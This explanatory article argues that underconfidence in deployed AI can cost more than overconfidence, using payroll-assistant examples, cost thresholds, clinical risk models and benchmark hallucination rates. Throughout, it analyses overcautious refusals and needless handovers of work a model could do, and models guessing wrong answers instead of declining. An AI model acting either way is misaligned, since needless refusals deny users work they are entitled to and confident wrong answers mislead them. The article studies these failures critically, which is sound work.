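# When underconfidence is the more dangerous miscalibration in deployed AI

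## What does it mean for an AI system to be underconfident?

An AI system is underconfident when it states a lower probability of being right than its record supports, and overconfident when it states a higher one. Both are failures of calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the system is right. If a system is well calibrated, about eighty of every hundred answers it marks "80% sure" are right. Calibration matters in practice because a system can use its stated probability to decide whether to answer a question or whether to ask a person before running a command.

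Suppose two assistants handle payroll questions for a company's staff. Both are meant to answer if their probability of being right is above 75%, and otherwise to pass the question to the payroll office. On one kind of question, assistant A is right 85% of the time but reports 70% confidence, so it passes the question on. Assistant B is right only 65% of the time but reports 80%, so it answers. A is underconfident by 15 points and B is overconfident by the same amount, and each makes the wrong decision under the rule as a result. Over a hundred such questions, A passes them all to the payroll office, including about 85 it would have answered correctly. B answers them all and gets about 35 wrong.

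A makes cautious errors, which means it refuses, warns or hands over when acting would have been better. B makes bold errors, acting or staying quiet when it should have held back or given a warning. B's errors are also silent, meaning nothing reveals them at the time, because a wrong answer about overtime pay looks just like a right one. A faulty command that crashes at once is a bold error but not a silent one. The payroll office sees every handover A makes but can't tell which were unnecessary.

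"Better" here means better given the odds at the time of the decision, so B was wrong to answer even though 65 of its answers were correct. Likewise, a calibrated assistant that is right 70% of the time makes no error when it hands over under the 75% rule, even though most of its answers would have been right. When researchers cannot reconstruct the odds, they have to count outcomes, and then even an ideal policy appears to make some errors of both kinds.

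### Reading a calibration plot

Researchers check calibration by grouping a system's answers according to the probability it gave each one and counting how many in each group were right. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) formally defines perfect calibration as Pr(Z = 1 | C) = C, where C is the stated confidence and Z is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This means that among the answers given with confidence C, a share C is correct.

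A calibration plot shows stated confidence on the horizontal axis and observed accuracy on the vertical axis, so a perfectly calibrated system follows the diagonal. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) explains that a curve below the diagonal indicates overconfidence and a curve above it indicates underconfidence. The same system can be overconfident at some confidence levels and underconfident at others. The invented figures below describe a system that answered 500 questions, 100 at each of five confidence levels.

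| Stated confidence | Right, out of 100 | Stated minus observed | Place on the plot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 62 | −12 points | above the diagonal (underconfident) |
| 60% | 68 | −8 points | above the diagonal (underconfident) |
| 70% | 70 | 0 | on the diagonal |
| 80% | 72 | +8 points | below the diagonal (overconfident) |
| 90% | 78 | +12 points | below the diagonal (overconfident) |

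The gaps cancel over all 500 answers, so the system states 70% confidence on average and is right 70% of the time. In *Calibration*, a paper on models that predict patients' risk of disease, Van Calster and colleagues (2019) call this agreement of averages "mean calibration" and rank it as the least demanding of four levels. Their third level is agreement at each stated value, which the plot displays. For a precise curve, they cite a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the predicted event and 200 without it. The table would fall short of that, with only 150 wrong answers.

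Single-number summaries lose information in different ways. Expected calibration error averages the size of the gaps and ignores their direction. It is 8 points for the table, and would be the same if every row were underconfident by 8 points. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) subtract the true success rate from the average predicted one, so a negative result means underconfidence. That measure gives zero for the table because the overconfident and underconfident rows cancel out. Readers need the individual rows to see where a system is underconfident and where it is overconfident.

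Good calibration also does not imply that a system can tell its right answers from its wrong ones, an ability researchers call discrimination. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors* describes the extreme case of a system that attaches its overall accuracy to every answer. If the system in the table assigned 70% confidence to all five hundred answers, it would be perfectly calibrated, with no underconfidence. Under the payroll rule, it would still hand over every question, including any it was bound to get right.

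### Low confidence or a strict threshold

Caution alone does not show that a system is underconfident. The more common alternative explanation is a strict action threshold, the confidence level below which a system refuses, warns or hands over instead of acting. In the payroll rule, this threshold is 75%. The right threshold depends on how bad a wrong action is compared with a handover. Only the probability can be miscalibrated, because a threshold, even a badly chosen one, is not a prediction that can be checked against right and wrong answers.

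Users see the same behaviour either way. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, work through the algebra for AI agents that either carry out their own decision or escalate it, which means passing it to a person. Let p be the true probability that the agent is right, μ a constant bias in its estimate, and τ its threshold. The agent escalates when

p + μ < τ, which is the same as p < τ − μ.

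For assistant A, μ is −15 points, so A behaves exactly like a calibrated assistant, C, with a threshold of 90%. C is right 85% of the time, reports 85%, and hands the question over because its owner requires 90%. The payroll office gets the same hundred questions from A as it would from C.

The equivalence is exact only if the bias is the same at every level of confidence, which is not true of the system in the table. It also covers only what the assistants do, not the probabilities they report, and A's 70% misleads anyone who relies on it, whereas C's 85% does not. Fixing A means improving its probabilities, while C's owner needs to ask whether requiring 90% was sensible.

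Experiments on language models, the systems behind chatbots, have separated a model's confidence from its willingness to act on it. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) treats abstaining as a two-stage process in which a model forms a confidence and then compares it with a threshold. The researchers asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, a thousand multiple-choice questions and told it to abstain whenever its confidence fell below a stated level. They had already measured its confidence from the probabilities it gave to the answer options, rescaled to match its accuracy on other questions. A statistical model fitted to its choices estimated that, when told to abstain below about 46% confidence, GPT-4o was as likely to abstain as to answer at 80% confidence. The confidence figure was sound, so the excess caution arose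 at the second stage. The prompt may explain part of this caution, because it made abstaining more attractive than guessing by describing it as seeking an oracle's advice.

A model can also be overconfident and still reluctant to act. Barkan and colleagues offered models nine coding contracts in a row, each paying $1 for success and costing $1 for failure, so accepting made sense whenever the chance of success was above one half. They chose the contracts so that the true chance was exactly one half. Claude Sonnet 3.5, a 2024 model from Anthropic, came to accept only about half of the contracts as it gained experience, even though its stated chance of success remained too high. Someone who saw only the refusals might have concluded that the model was underconfident.

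Sometimes a model's abstentions are explained by neither its confidence nor a threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, gave small open models a stated threshold and counted how often they abstained. At a threshold of 75%, adding one line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point, so the models were reacting to the wording. Anyone who reports a refusal rate as evidence of a system's low confidence should first rule out the effect of wording.

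A model may also have no single confidence to measure. It can state a figure, or researchers can compute one from the probabilities it assigns to possible answers. In the four models that Kumaran and colleagues studied, the two kinds of figure correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju instead infer a model's confidence from how often it escalates. They first tell the model how accurate a simple prediction rule is for the case at hand and record how often the model escalates at each level of accuracy. Then they withhold that information and work out which accuracy would have produced the escalation rate they now see. This assumes that the model applies the same threshold with and without the information. If the model applies a stricter threshold without it, the method will record that as underconfidence.

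### Alarms, filters and the direction of an error

"Overconfident" and "underconfident" are easy to confuse when describing alarms and filters, because the probabilities these systems give usually refer to danger. A misuse filter, for instance, estimates the probability that a request to an AI system is harmful and blocks the request if the estimate is high enough. Suppose a filter blocks anything above 20%, and it assigns a 30% chance of harm to a kind of request that is harmful 10% of the time. The filter is overconfident that these requests are harmful and, equally, underconfident that they are harmless, because it puts that chance at 70% when the record supports 90%. Readers could easily miss that an "overconfident" filter and an "underconfident" assistant err in the same direction.

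Classifying errors by whether the result was too cautious or too bold avoids confusion. A needless block or warning is a cautious error, whatever the underlying score measured, and a missed alarm is a bold error, even if it happened because the detector's confidence that there was danger was too low.

Van Calster and colleagues describe two models that predict the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease and are about equally good at telling higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones. With 20% risk as the cut-off for intervention, the well-calibrated model, QRISK2-2011, would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74. NICE Framingham, which overestimates risk, would select 206. Under the classification above, the surplus is cautious error, because the model flags men whom a calibrated one would not. It also means treating men who did not need it, so "cautious" should not imply approval.

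### The fallback, and the presumption in favour of caution

The harm from a cautious error depends heavily on the fallback, which is what happens when the system does not act. In the payroll example, the fallback is a clerk who knows the rules. In other cases it may be a weaker tool, or there may be no fallback, as when someone asks a medical question at night and is only told to see a doctor.

An underconfident system holds back answers that are probably right, as well as those that are probably wrong. People often assume that this caution is safe, because a needless refusal wastes little more than time. Kumaran and colleagues make a more measured claim, that low-confidence answers to high-stakes questions, for example in medicine, are "usually more harmful than refusals". That is plausible, given the "usually", but it concerns answers that are probably wrong.

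Computer security has an older version of the presumption. Massacci's *Is 'deny access' a valid 'fail-safe default' principle for building security* examines a 1975 design principle under which a system denies access unless someone has granted it. Part of the original argument was that people soon notice when a mechanism wrongly refuses permission, but may not notice in normal use when one wrongly allows access. This is a good argument against silent errors, but it applies only partly to AI, because a user who receives a refusal often cannot tell that the system could have done the job.

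The other part of the argument was that denial leaves everyone in a safe state. Massacci grants this for systems that give out information, because a user whose request fails still knows what he knew before. He doubts it for systems that control physical things. In Lappeenranta, Finland, an attack cut a heating system's internet connection, and the software followed its error-handling routine, restarting the heaters to re-establish the connection. The attack continued, so the heaters kept restarting, and eventually the system fell back to shutting off the heat. Residents had a freezing week before manual disconnection ended the loop.

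AI developers do not treat the presumption as settled either. Askell and Carlsmith write in *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic uses to train its Claude models, that "unhelpfulness is never trivially 'safe'" and that the risks of over-caution are just as real as those of harm. The same document tells Claude to lean towards the most cautious action available if departing from what operators or users want seems warranted. The passages are compatible because the second compares declining or raising a concern with drastic steps Claude might take on its own initiative. Together, they show that what counts as cautious depends heavily on the alternative.

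The presumption, which evidence could overturn, is that underconfidence does less harm than overconfidence of the same size. Suppose assistants A and B are both off by 15 points, but A is underconfident and B is overconfident. A is very likely safer in a well-staffed payroll office. If the office has one clerk and a week's backlog, somebody would have to check whether A is still safer.

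## When does the same miscalibration cost more on the cautious side?

The payroll company's 75% rule makes sense if a wrong answer costs four times as much as a handover. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju derive rules of this kind from two costs. Handing a decision to a person costs c_l, which covers the person's time and effort. A wrong action costs c_w, which is larger, and a right action costs nothing. If an agent's probability of being right is p, its expected cost is (1 − p) × c_w when it acts and c_l when it hands over. Acting is therefore cheaper whenever

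p > 1 − c_l/c_w.

With c_l = 1 and c_w = 4, this break-even threshold, τ, is 75%. An agent that is right 75% of the time makes one mistake in every four actions, so its mistakes cost an average of 1 per action, the same as a handover.

C. K. Chow published this rule in 1970, long before AI agents, for classifiers that could decline to classify a case. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the rule does not require the exact probability. If declining is a fifth as bad as a mistake, the classifier should answer when its chance of being right is above 80%, whether that chance is 88% or 96%. Miscalibration therefore does harm under such a rule only if it moves a case across the threshold.

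DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove two theorems about the threshold. The first is that, for a calibrated agent, 1 − c_l/c_w is the only threshold that minimises expected cost. The proof compares the two costs case by case, since any other threshold assigns some cases the option with the higher expected cost. The threshold is unique only if some cases fall close to it. If an agent's chance of being right never falls between 70% and 80%, every threshold in that range works equally well.

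Their second theorem is that a constant bias raises expected cost, and that a larger bias in the same direction raises it further. A biased agent is equivalent to a calibrated one with a shifted threshold, so the proof only needs to track how expected cost changes as the threshold moves. Raising the threshold slightly above s means handing over the cases in which the agent's chance of being right is s. Each of these cases then costs c_l instead of (1 − s) × c_w. This change lowers expected cost when s is below τ and raises it when s is above τ, so expected cost is lowest at τ and rises on both sides.

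The theorem does not determine how quickly the harm grows in each direction, so 15 points of underconfidence could be more or less harmful than 15 points of overconfidence.

### Equal biases, unequal losses

In the same cost model, a system that is underconfident by m hands over the cases with p between τ and τ + m, which it should have acted on. When p is τ + t, handing over costs c_l, while acting would have cost (1 − τ − t) × c_w. Because c_l equals (1 − τ) × c_w, handing over costs t × c_w more than acting.

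A system that is overconfident by m acts on cases with p between τ − m and τ. When p is τ − t, acting costs (1 − τ + t) × c_w, which is t × c_w more than a handover. An underconfident system wastes the same amount when it hands over a case with p at τ + t.

Let f be the density of cases, so that the area under f between two probabilities is the number of cases there. Adding up the waste gives the excess cost, meaning the expected cost beyond that of the best policy for the same cases:

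Underconfidence: c_w × ∫₀ᵐ t · f(τ + t) dt

Overconfidence: c_w × ∫₀ᵐ t · f(τ − t) dt

The only difference is which side of the threshold the cases lie on. Only overconfidence leads to extra wrong actions, but c_w appears in both lines because the threshold depends on how bad a wrong action is. The worse it is, the higher the threshold, and the more often the system is right in cases just below it, where it should have held back.

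The direction of a small bias hardly matters. If f is roughly level around the threshold, both integrals come to about c_w × f(τ) × m²/2, so doubling the bias quadruples the loss. If f slopes upwards there, underconfidence causes a larger loss than overconfidence, by roughly (2/3) × c_w × m³ × the slope of f. This gap is proportional to the cube of the bias, so it shrinks faster than the loss as calibration improves.

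Larger biases can produce very unequal losses. Suppose the payroll assistant gets 800 questions and is right 85% of the time on some and 65% of the time on the rest. The table gives the total cost when c_l = 1 and c_w = 4, with the excess cost in brackets.

| Questions | Calibrated | Underconfident by 15 points | Overconfident by 15 points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 700 at 85%, 100 at 65% | 520 | 800 (+280) | 560 (+40) |
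| 100 at 85%, 700 at 65% | 760 | 800 (+40) | 1,040 (+280) |

When an answer has an 85% chance of being correct, handing the question over has an expected loss of 1, while answering would have one of 0.15 × 4 = 0.6. When the chance is 65%, answering has an expected loss of 0.35 × 4 = 1.4, while handing over would have one of 1. The needless handover and the unwise answer each add 0.4 to the expected loss, so the totals depend only on how many of each there are.

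In the first row, the underconfident assistant hands over every question, so it gives no wrong answers. The overconfident one answers every question and gets 140 wrong. A manager who counted only wrong answers would choose the underconfident assistant, even though it costs the company 240 more.

A capable assistant is likely to look more like the first row than the second, since most of its questions lie above the threshold. With a bias of 15 points, underconfidence does harm only when the assistant's true accuracy is between 75% and 90%. An assistant that was right 95% of the time would report 80% and still answer. Underconfidence is therefore most harmful for a system that is good enough to act but not by a wide margin, and further improvement can reduce the harm.

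A real system's bias usually varies with its confidence. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) proves a formula that covers this. At each stated probability, if miscalibration changes the decision, the resulting loss is the distance between the observed success rate and the threshold, multiplied by the stakes; otherwise the loss is zero. With the two costs used here, the stakes equal c_w, and the formula gives the same t × c_w per case.

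They also show that a calibrated system still loses more than it has to if it cannot tell its stronger answers from its weaker ones. Suppose an assistant reports 80% confidence on every question in a group, but is right 95% of the time on half of them and 65% on the other half. It answers them all and loses an average of 0.4 per question in the weaker half.

### What supports the presumption for caution

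Equal biases may waste equal amounts at equal distances, but the best argument for presuming that caution is safer concerns the worst case. A handover wastes at most c_l, when the system was certain to be right, and an action wastes at most c_w − c_l, when the system was certain to be wrong. The second limit is nearly c_w if c_l is small. In the payroll example the limits are 1 and 3, so a company that knows nothing about its assistant's calibration can cap its waste at 1 per question by having the assistant hand everything over.

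This argument applies to large errors. A 15-point bias can lose at most 0.15 × 4 = 0.6 per question, whether the model is underconfident or overconfident. The maximum loss is lower for underconfidence only when the bias exceeds c_l/c_w, which is 25 points here, because no case can have a probability above 100%. With a 40-point bias, the maximum loss is 1 for underconfidence and 1.6 for overconfidence.

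High stakes bring that point much closer. If a wrong action is 100 times as bad as a handover, the threshold is 99%, with only one point of room above it. Counting a handover as a loss of 1, a bias of 15 points can then add a loss of up to 15 per case through overconfidence and no more than 1 through underconfidence. The total loss also depends on the number of cases. Suppose a system is right 99.9% of the time on 2,000 cases and 85% of the time on 100 others. Underconfidence of 15 points adds 0.9 on each of the 2,000, or 1,800 in all. Overconfidence of the same size adds 14 on each of the 100, or 1,400 in all, so underconfidence does more harm here even though a mistake is as bad as 100 handovers.

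A company may know roughly how large the miscalibration is but not its direction. For this situation, Rothblum and Yona (2022), in *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*, look for the threshold with the smallest worst-case loss. They write about doctors deciding whom to treat, but the same mathematics applies here. If no stated probability is off by more than 15 points, the company should keep its ordinary threshold as long as that threshold is between 15% and 85%. The payroll rule therefore stays at 75%, and uncertainty about direction alone is no reason for extra caution there.

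Outside that range, an ordinary threshold of 90% should become 95%, and if the ordinary threshold is 92.5% or higher, the system should hand over everything. People who favour caution rarely mention the opposite case, where handovers are so expensive that the ordinary threshold is 7.5% or lower and the system should act on everything.

Rothblum and Yona tested a version of this approach on data from 2,159 patients with traumatic brain injury. The adjusted thresholds improved decisions when the researchers fitted their risk model to few patients, but with more patients, assuming a large miscalibration made the model much less useful. A safety margin therefore has to match the likely error.

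*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) offers evidence both for and against caution. The study used a classifier to judge whether the Columbia River at The Dalles was above 18°C on a given day, since water that warm can harm salmon. Its main scenario assigns a penalty of 1 to an expert review, 3 to a false alarm and 100 to a missed warm day. Without retraining, the classifier had error rates from about 34% to 83% at ten other river stations. A check for unfamiliar data flagged every day at every station, so every prediction went to expert review. Reviewing everything had the lowest penalty of the policies tested at eight of the ten stations, assuming that reviewers never erred and had unlimited time.

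On the original river, where the classifier was about 93% accurate, more caution gave a worse result. A simple confidence rule sent 31% of days to review and had a penalty of 0.416 per day. A more elaborate estimate of the risk of error sent 44% to review and had a penalty of 0.567 per day. Extra reviews account for 0.13 of the 0.151 difference, even though a missed warm day carried the same penalty as 100 reviews.

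### When the fallback is costly, missing or often wrong

A handover is sure to do little harm only if the fallback is easy to use and reliable. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) assumes such a fallback when it argues for caution in its study of ASHAs, who are community health workers in India. If an ASHA rejects a correct answer from a chatbot, the paper argues, she returns to the existing standard of care, which is her training, her supervisors and her peers. If she acts on a wrong answer, she may give a patient the wrong dose.

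The argument is about answers that workers reject, but it applies equally to answers that an underconfident chatbot withholds. It is convincing where existing care is good. But suppose the chatbot would be right about a kind of dose 85% of the time, and the worker on her own 70%. Withholding a hundred such answers would then lead to about fifteen more wrong doses, and the phrase "existing standard of care" would make the fallback sound better than it is.

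DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's model cannot capture this because it defines the right answer as whatever the person prefers, so the person an agent defers to can never be wrong. In their loan data, for instance, an agent is right if it predicts the recorded decision, whether or not that decision was sound. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) identifies the same assumption in Chow's rule, which it treats as the special case of deferring to a second model that is never wrong.

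Removing the assumption takes one more term. If the person is right with probability q, a handover costs c_l plus (1 − q) × c_w for the person's own mistakes. Acting is cheaper when

p > q − c_l/c_w.

*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) derives this threshold for a small language model that can pass its task to a larger one. The excess-cost formulas stay the same except for the new threshold, but the limits on waste change. A needless handover can now waste up to c_l + (1 − q) × c_w, because it may replace a right answer with a wrong one. The next table shows the results for the payroll example, with c_w = 4 throughout.

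| Fallback | Best threshold | Most a handover can waste | Most an action can waste |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clerk is always right, handover costs 1 | 75% | 1 | 3 |
| Clerk is right 90% of the time, handover costs 1 | 65% | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| Clerk is right 75% of the time, handover costs 1 | 50% | 2 | 2 |
| Clerk is always right, but a backlog raises the cost to 2 | 50% | 2 | 2 |
| No clerk, and an unanswered question costs 3 | 25% | 3 | 1 |

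When the best threshold falls below 50%, the presumption reverses, and the worst handover wastes more than the worst action. The last row shows that this can happen without anyone making a mistake. If nobody is there to take over, c_l becomes the harm of leaving the job undone. Someone asking about a deadline tonight may lose almost as much from getting no answer as from getting a wrong one.

A company may also fail to notice that its fallback has deteriorated. Suppose a backlog doubles the cost of a handover from 1 to 2, but the payroll rule stays at 75%. Assistant A, which is right 85% of the time but reports 70% confidence, now wastes 1.4 per handover instead of 0.4. Assistant B, which is right 65% of the time but reports 80%, answers at an expected cost of 1.4, saving 0.6 per question compared with a handover. A is no longer the safer of the two, because B's overconfidence offsets a threshold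 that has become too strict. If the company lowered the rule to 50%, A would answer these questions too, and its underconfidence would do harm only on questions where its true accuracy is between 50% and 65%.

Yu and colleagues prove that handing a set of cases to a reviewer raises overall accuracy only if the reviewer is more accurate on those cases than the system is. For their river classifier, the break-even accuracy was about 93%. In simulations, even a reviewer who was right 90% of the time lowered overall accuracy from 92.7% to 91.3%, while one who was right 95% of the time raised it to 93.6%.

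That comparison leaves out the loss from review itself. When Yu and colleagues reduced the penalty for a missed warm day from 100 to 5, their policy incurred a loss of 0.275 per day, compared with 0.268 without review, even though the reviewer was perfect.

In the formula, q should be the fallback's accuracy on the cases it would receive, which may be well below its average. Shaikh gave 257 programming tasks to a small coding model and a larger one from the same family. The larger model solved 81% of them overall, but only 56% (54 of 97) of those the smaller model had failed. Tasks that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other. Using 81% as q would probably set the threshold too high for the difficult cases, where handovers are most common.

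The handover itself can also do damage. *The Handoff Tax* (2026) describes coding agents that switched from a cheaper model to a stronger one partway through a task. When the stronger model continued from the unedited record of the earlier work, it recovered less than half of the quality gap between the two models. For a pair of Claude models, starting the stronger one afresh solved more tasks than having it continue, and cost less even with the discarded work included. An estimate of c_l based on the price of the stronger model alone would have been too low, and an estimate of q based on its usual performance would have been too high.

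### Worse than having no model

Medical researchers often ask whether a miscalibrated model is better than none, which is a more basic question than how it compares with a calibrated one. A doctor without a model can treat everybody or nobody, while a doctor with one treats the patients whose predicted risk exceeds a threshold t. The threshold reflects how bad needless treatment is compared with a missed case. A threshold of 20% means that treating one patient who needs it justifies treating four who don't.

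The usual measure is net benefit:

Net benefit = (true positives − false positives × t/(1 − t)) / number of patients

True positives are treated patients who have the disease or would develop it, and false positives are all other treated patients. Treating nobody scores zero. Treating everybody scores above zero if the share of patients with the disease, called the event rate, is higher than t, and below zero if it is lower.

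In *Calibration of risk prediction models*, Van Calster and Vickers (2015) simulated models with different kinds of miscalibration, using half a million patients for each setting. Miscalibration always reduced net benefit. Overestimating risk could make a model worse than treating nobody at thresholds above the event rate, and underestimating risk could make it worse than treating everybody at thresholds below that rate. Both outcomes were less likely for models that separated high-risk from low-risk patients well.

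Overestimating risk is an error on the cautious side because it leads to needless treatment. The simulations therefore show that excessive caution, like excessive boldness, can be worse than having no model. Excessive caution has this effect when the disease is rare compared with the treatment threshold, because treating nobody is already reasonable and the model mostly leads to treating patients who should have been left alone.

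Both failures occur in practice. NICE Framingham, the cardiovascular model that overestimates risk, was worse than treating nobody at thresholds of around 20% and higher. Only 8.7% of the men and 6.6% of the women used to check it developed cardiovascular disease. Van Calster and Vickers cite a study of men referred for prostate biopsy, 41% of whom had cancer. The Sunnybrook model underestimated risk at low thresholds, and at some of them it was worse than assuming every man had cancer. A second model overestimated risk at high thresholds and was sometimes worse than assuming no man had cancer.

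In the simulations, predictions that were too close to the average risk never made a model worse than both defaults, treating everybody and treating nobody. The model's decisions moved towards treating everybody at low thresholds and nobody at high ones. Such predictions waste information, but they do not lead doctors to treat the wrong patients based on it.

Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none*, shows that a model beats treating nobody exactly when the event rate among the patients it selects is above t, and beats treating everybody exactly when the event rate among those it leaves out is below t. Hoessly notes that chance can push observed rates to the wrong side of t in a small sample, so a single bad result does not prove miscalibration.

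The same test works for an AI system with a reliable fallback. Letting the system choose which cases to hand over is better than handing over everything if its accuracy on the cases it acts on is above τ, and better than having it act on everything if its accuracy on the cases it hands over would have been below τ. In the first row of the payroll example, the underconfident assistant hands over 800 questions, 82.5% of which it would have answered correctly. That is above the 75% threshold, so letting it answer everything would reduce the company's cost from 800 to 560.

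The payroll office cannot tell which questions the assistant handed over unnecessarily, so checking takes extra work. The company has to have the assistant draft answers to those questions too and compare them with the clerk's. Otherwise it could, without knowing it, keep a threshold that is worse than having none.

### The case against confident mistakes

Shaikh sees overconfidence rather than underconfidence as the main problem when a small model decides whether to consult a larger one, and calls confidently wrong predictions "the binding failure mode." If the small model fails at a task but its signals indicate success, it keeps the task and the error has its full consequences. Adjusting the threshold helps little, because no rule that uses the same signals can distinguish these failures from successes.

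Under Shaikh's main theorem, the excess cost at the break-even threshold is at most the cost of an error multiplied by the average absolute gap between the estimated and true probabilities of success. Underestimates therefore count as much as overestimates in this bound.

The evidence for the stronger claim comes from a simulation. The larger model is right 90% of the time, and the penalty is 0.15 for consulting it and 1 for an error, so the final threshold is 75%. Shaikh then took tasks the small model would fail and gave some of them the signals of success. As the share of these disguised failures rose from zero to 30%, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. Although the small model needed more help, it asked for it less often, on 37% of tasks instead of 47%.

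This shows that confident mistakes do serious harm, but not that they do more harm than needless handovers. The simulation leaves out the opposite case, tasks on which the small model would succeed despite showing signs of failure. A threshold cannot correct for those cases either, because they look like failures.

The costs in the simulation do favour Shaikh's conclusion. Keeping a hopeless task wastes 0.75, because it costs 1 and a handover would have cost 0.25. Handing over a task that the small model was certain to get right wastes 0.25. Keeping one hopeless task therefore wastes as much as handing over three that the small model would have got right. That ratio depends on a low-cost fallback that is right 90% of the time on every task, however hard. Shaikh acknowledges that constant reliability is unrealistic, and the programming test supports this. The larger model also failed on 43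 of the 97 tasks that the small model failed, so handing those over would have saved nothing.

If the larger model were right only 60% of the time, with the other costs unchanged, the threshold would drop to 45%. Keeping a task the smaller model was sure to fail would then waste 0.45, and handing over one it was sure to get right would waste 0.55.

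## Which way do current AI systems err?

Current AI models often give a wrong answer when they could have declined, though some do so far more than others. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently of their developers, asks each one thousands of factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, which the company published in November 2026, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra gave a wrong answer instead of declining on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, published a month earlier, gives rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

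The lowest rate on the current leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, is still 4%. Argon now shares it with Carbon. Carbon guesses less at medium effort than at high effort, the setting that produced the 11% figure.

### What the guessing rate measures

Artificial Analysis calls this figure the hallucination rate and calculates it as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

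The formula leaves out right answers, so GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% is the share of wrong answers among only the questions it did not get right. This rate can be much higher than the share of all questions a model gets wrong. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 gets 79% of the questions right, the best result on the leaderboard, and has a net score of 67, which is roughly the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. It must therefore get about 12% wrong and leave about 9% unanswered or half answered, which makes its hallucination rate about 57% (12 out of 21).

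A wrong answer is also not always a sign of overconfidence. The net score adds as much for a right answer as it subtracts for a wrong one, so answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. Suppose a calibrated model has a 60% chance of being right on every question. Its best policy is to answer them all, and its hallucination rate would then be 100%, because it never declined.

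A model can also lower its rate by being needlessly cautious. If it answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and declines 20, its rate is 50%. If it also declines 20 of the questions it had been getting right, its rate falls to 33%, even though it makes the same number of mistakes. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate on the leaderboard, at 8%, so a low rate doesn't show that a model knows a lot.

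Hallucination rates have moved in both directions this year. In the spring, The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* reported rates of 86% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then the most accurate model, and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. OpenAI's newer flagship has a lower rate than its predecessor, while Claude Opus 5.5 has a higher rate than Opus 4.7. These comparisons are rough because in October Artificial Analysis removed the questions that had become too easy.

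### Why grading rewards guessing

Many tests of AI models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right then earns p points on average, and declining earns none, so a model that wants the highest score should guess even when its chance is 1%. If a wrong answer instead loses k points, guessing pays only when

p > k/(1 + k).

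Deducting one point for each wrong answer sets the threshold at 50%. Matching the payroll company's 75% rule would require deducting three.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) attributes hallucination partly to this incentive and partly to pretraining, the stage at which a model learns to predict text. Kalai and colleagues show that pretraining would lead a model to produce errors even if the text contained none. Their proof links writing an answer to the easier task of judging whether a given answer is valid. A model that cannot tell valid answers from invalid ones will sometimes write an invalid one. A model that always replied "I don't know" would avoid these errors, but it would score zero under the usual grading.

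Artificial Analysis (2025) argues that the incentive affects both models and the companies that train them. It makes an exception for work such as coding new features, where an attempt that might fail is still useful. That seems right, since faulty code often fails when someone runs it, whereas a false date in an answer gives no sign that it is wrong.

But grading cannot be the whole explanation, because Google and OpenAI face the same public tests and their models' rates differ by as much as 55 points. Developers evidently have considerable control over how much their models guess.

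Some graders have since changed the incentive. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the Artificial Analysis test, cites Kalai and colleagues. The test penalises wrong answers but not abstentions. Artificial Analysis now gives accuracy on this test a 10% weight in its overall ranking of models and avoiding hallucination 5%, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

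That combination can overshoot. A model that gets 79 of 100 questions right, gets 12 wrong and declines 9 earns 7.9 and 2.14 points on the two components, or 10.04 in all. If it answers one of the declined questions correctly, its accuracy rises to 80%, but its hallucination rate also rises, from 57% to 60%, because its 12 wrong answers are now divided by the 20 questions it didn't answer correctly instead of 21. Its total falls to 10.00. The ranking would thus slightly penalise the model for correctly answering a question it had needlessly declined, whereas the net score would reward it.

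### Implicit thresholds and self-estimates

A guessing rate reflects both a model's confidence and its willingness to act on that confidence. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured the two separately in eight models from four families, using recorded human decisions about hotel bookings, loans, toxic comments and films. Each model made a prediction, such as whether a lender would approve an application, then either acted on it or escalated the case to a person. The prompt also gave the accuracy of a simple rule for similar cases, for instance that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700.

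The researchers fitted a straight line to each model's escalation rates at different levels of accuracy, and took the accuracy at which the line crosses 50% escalation as the model's implicit threshold. This threshold was 53% for GPT-5-mini, 56% for Qwen3.5-9B, 81% for Qwen3.5-397B, 85% for Mistral Small 24B, 91% for GPT-5-nano and 92% for Llama 4 Maverick. For Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B it was over 100%, meaning the fitted line stays above 50% escalation even at 100% accuracy. The straight line simplifies some uneven data, so the exact figures matter less than the spread.

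Neither model size nor family predicts the threshold. The larger Qwen model is more cautious than the smaller one, but the larger GPT-5 model is much less cautious than the smaller one. A company that switched from GPT-5-nano to GPT-5-mini would lower its threshold by 38 points, even if it didn't intend to.

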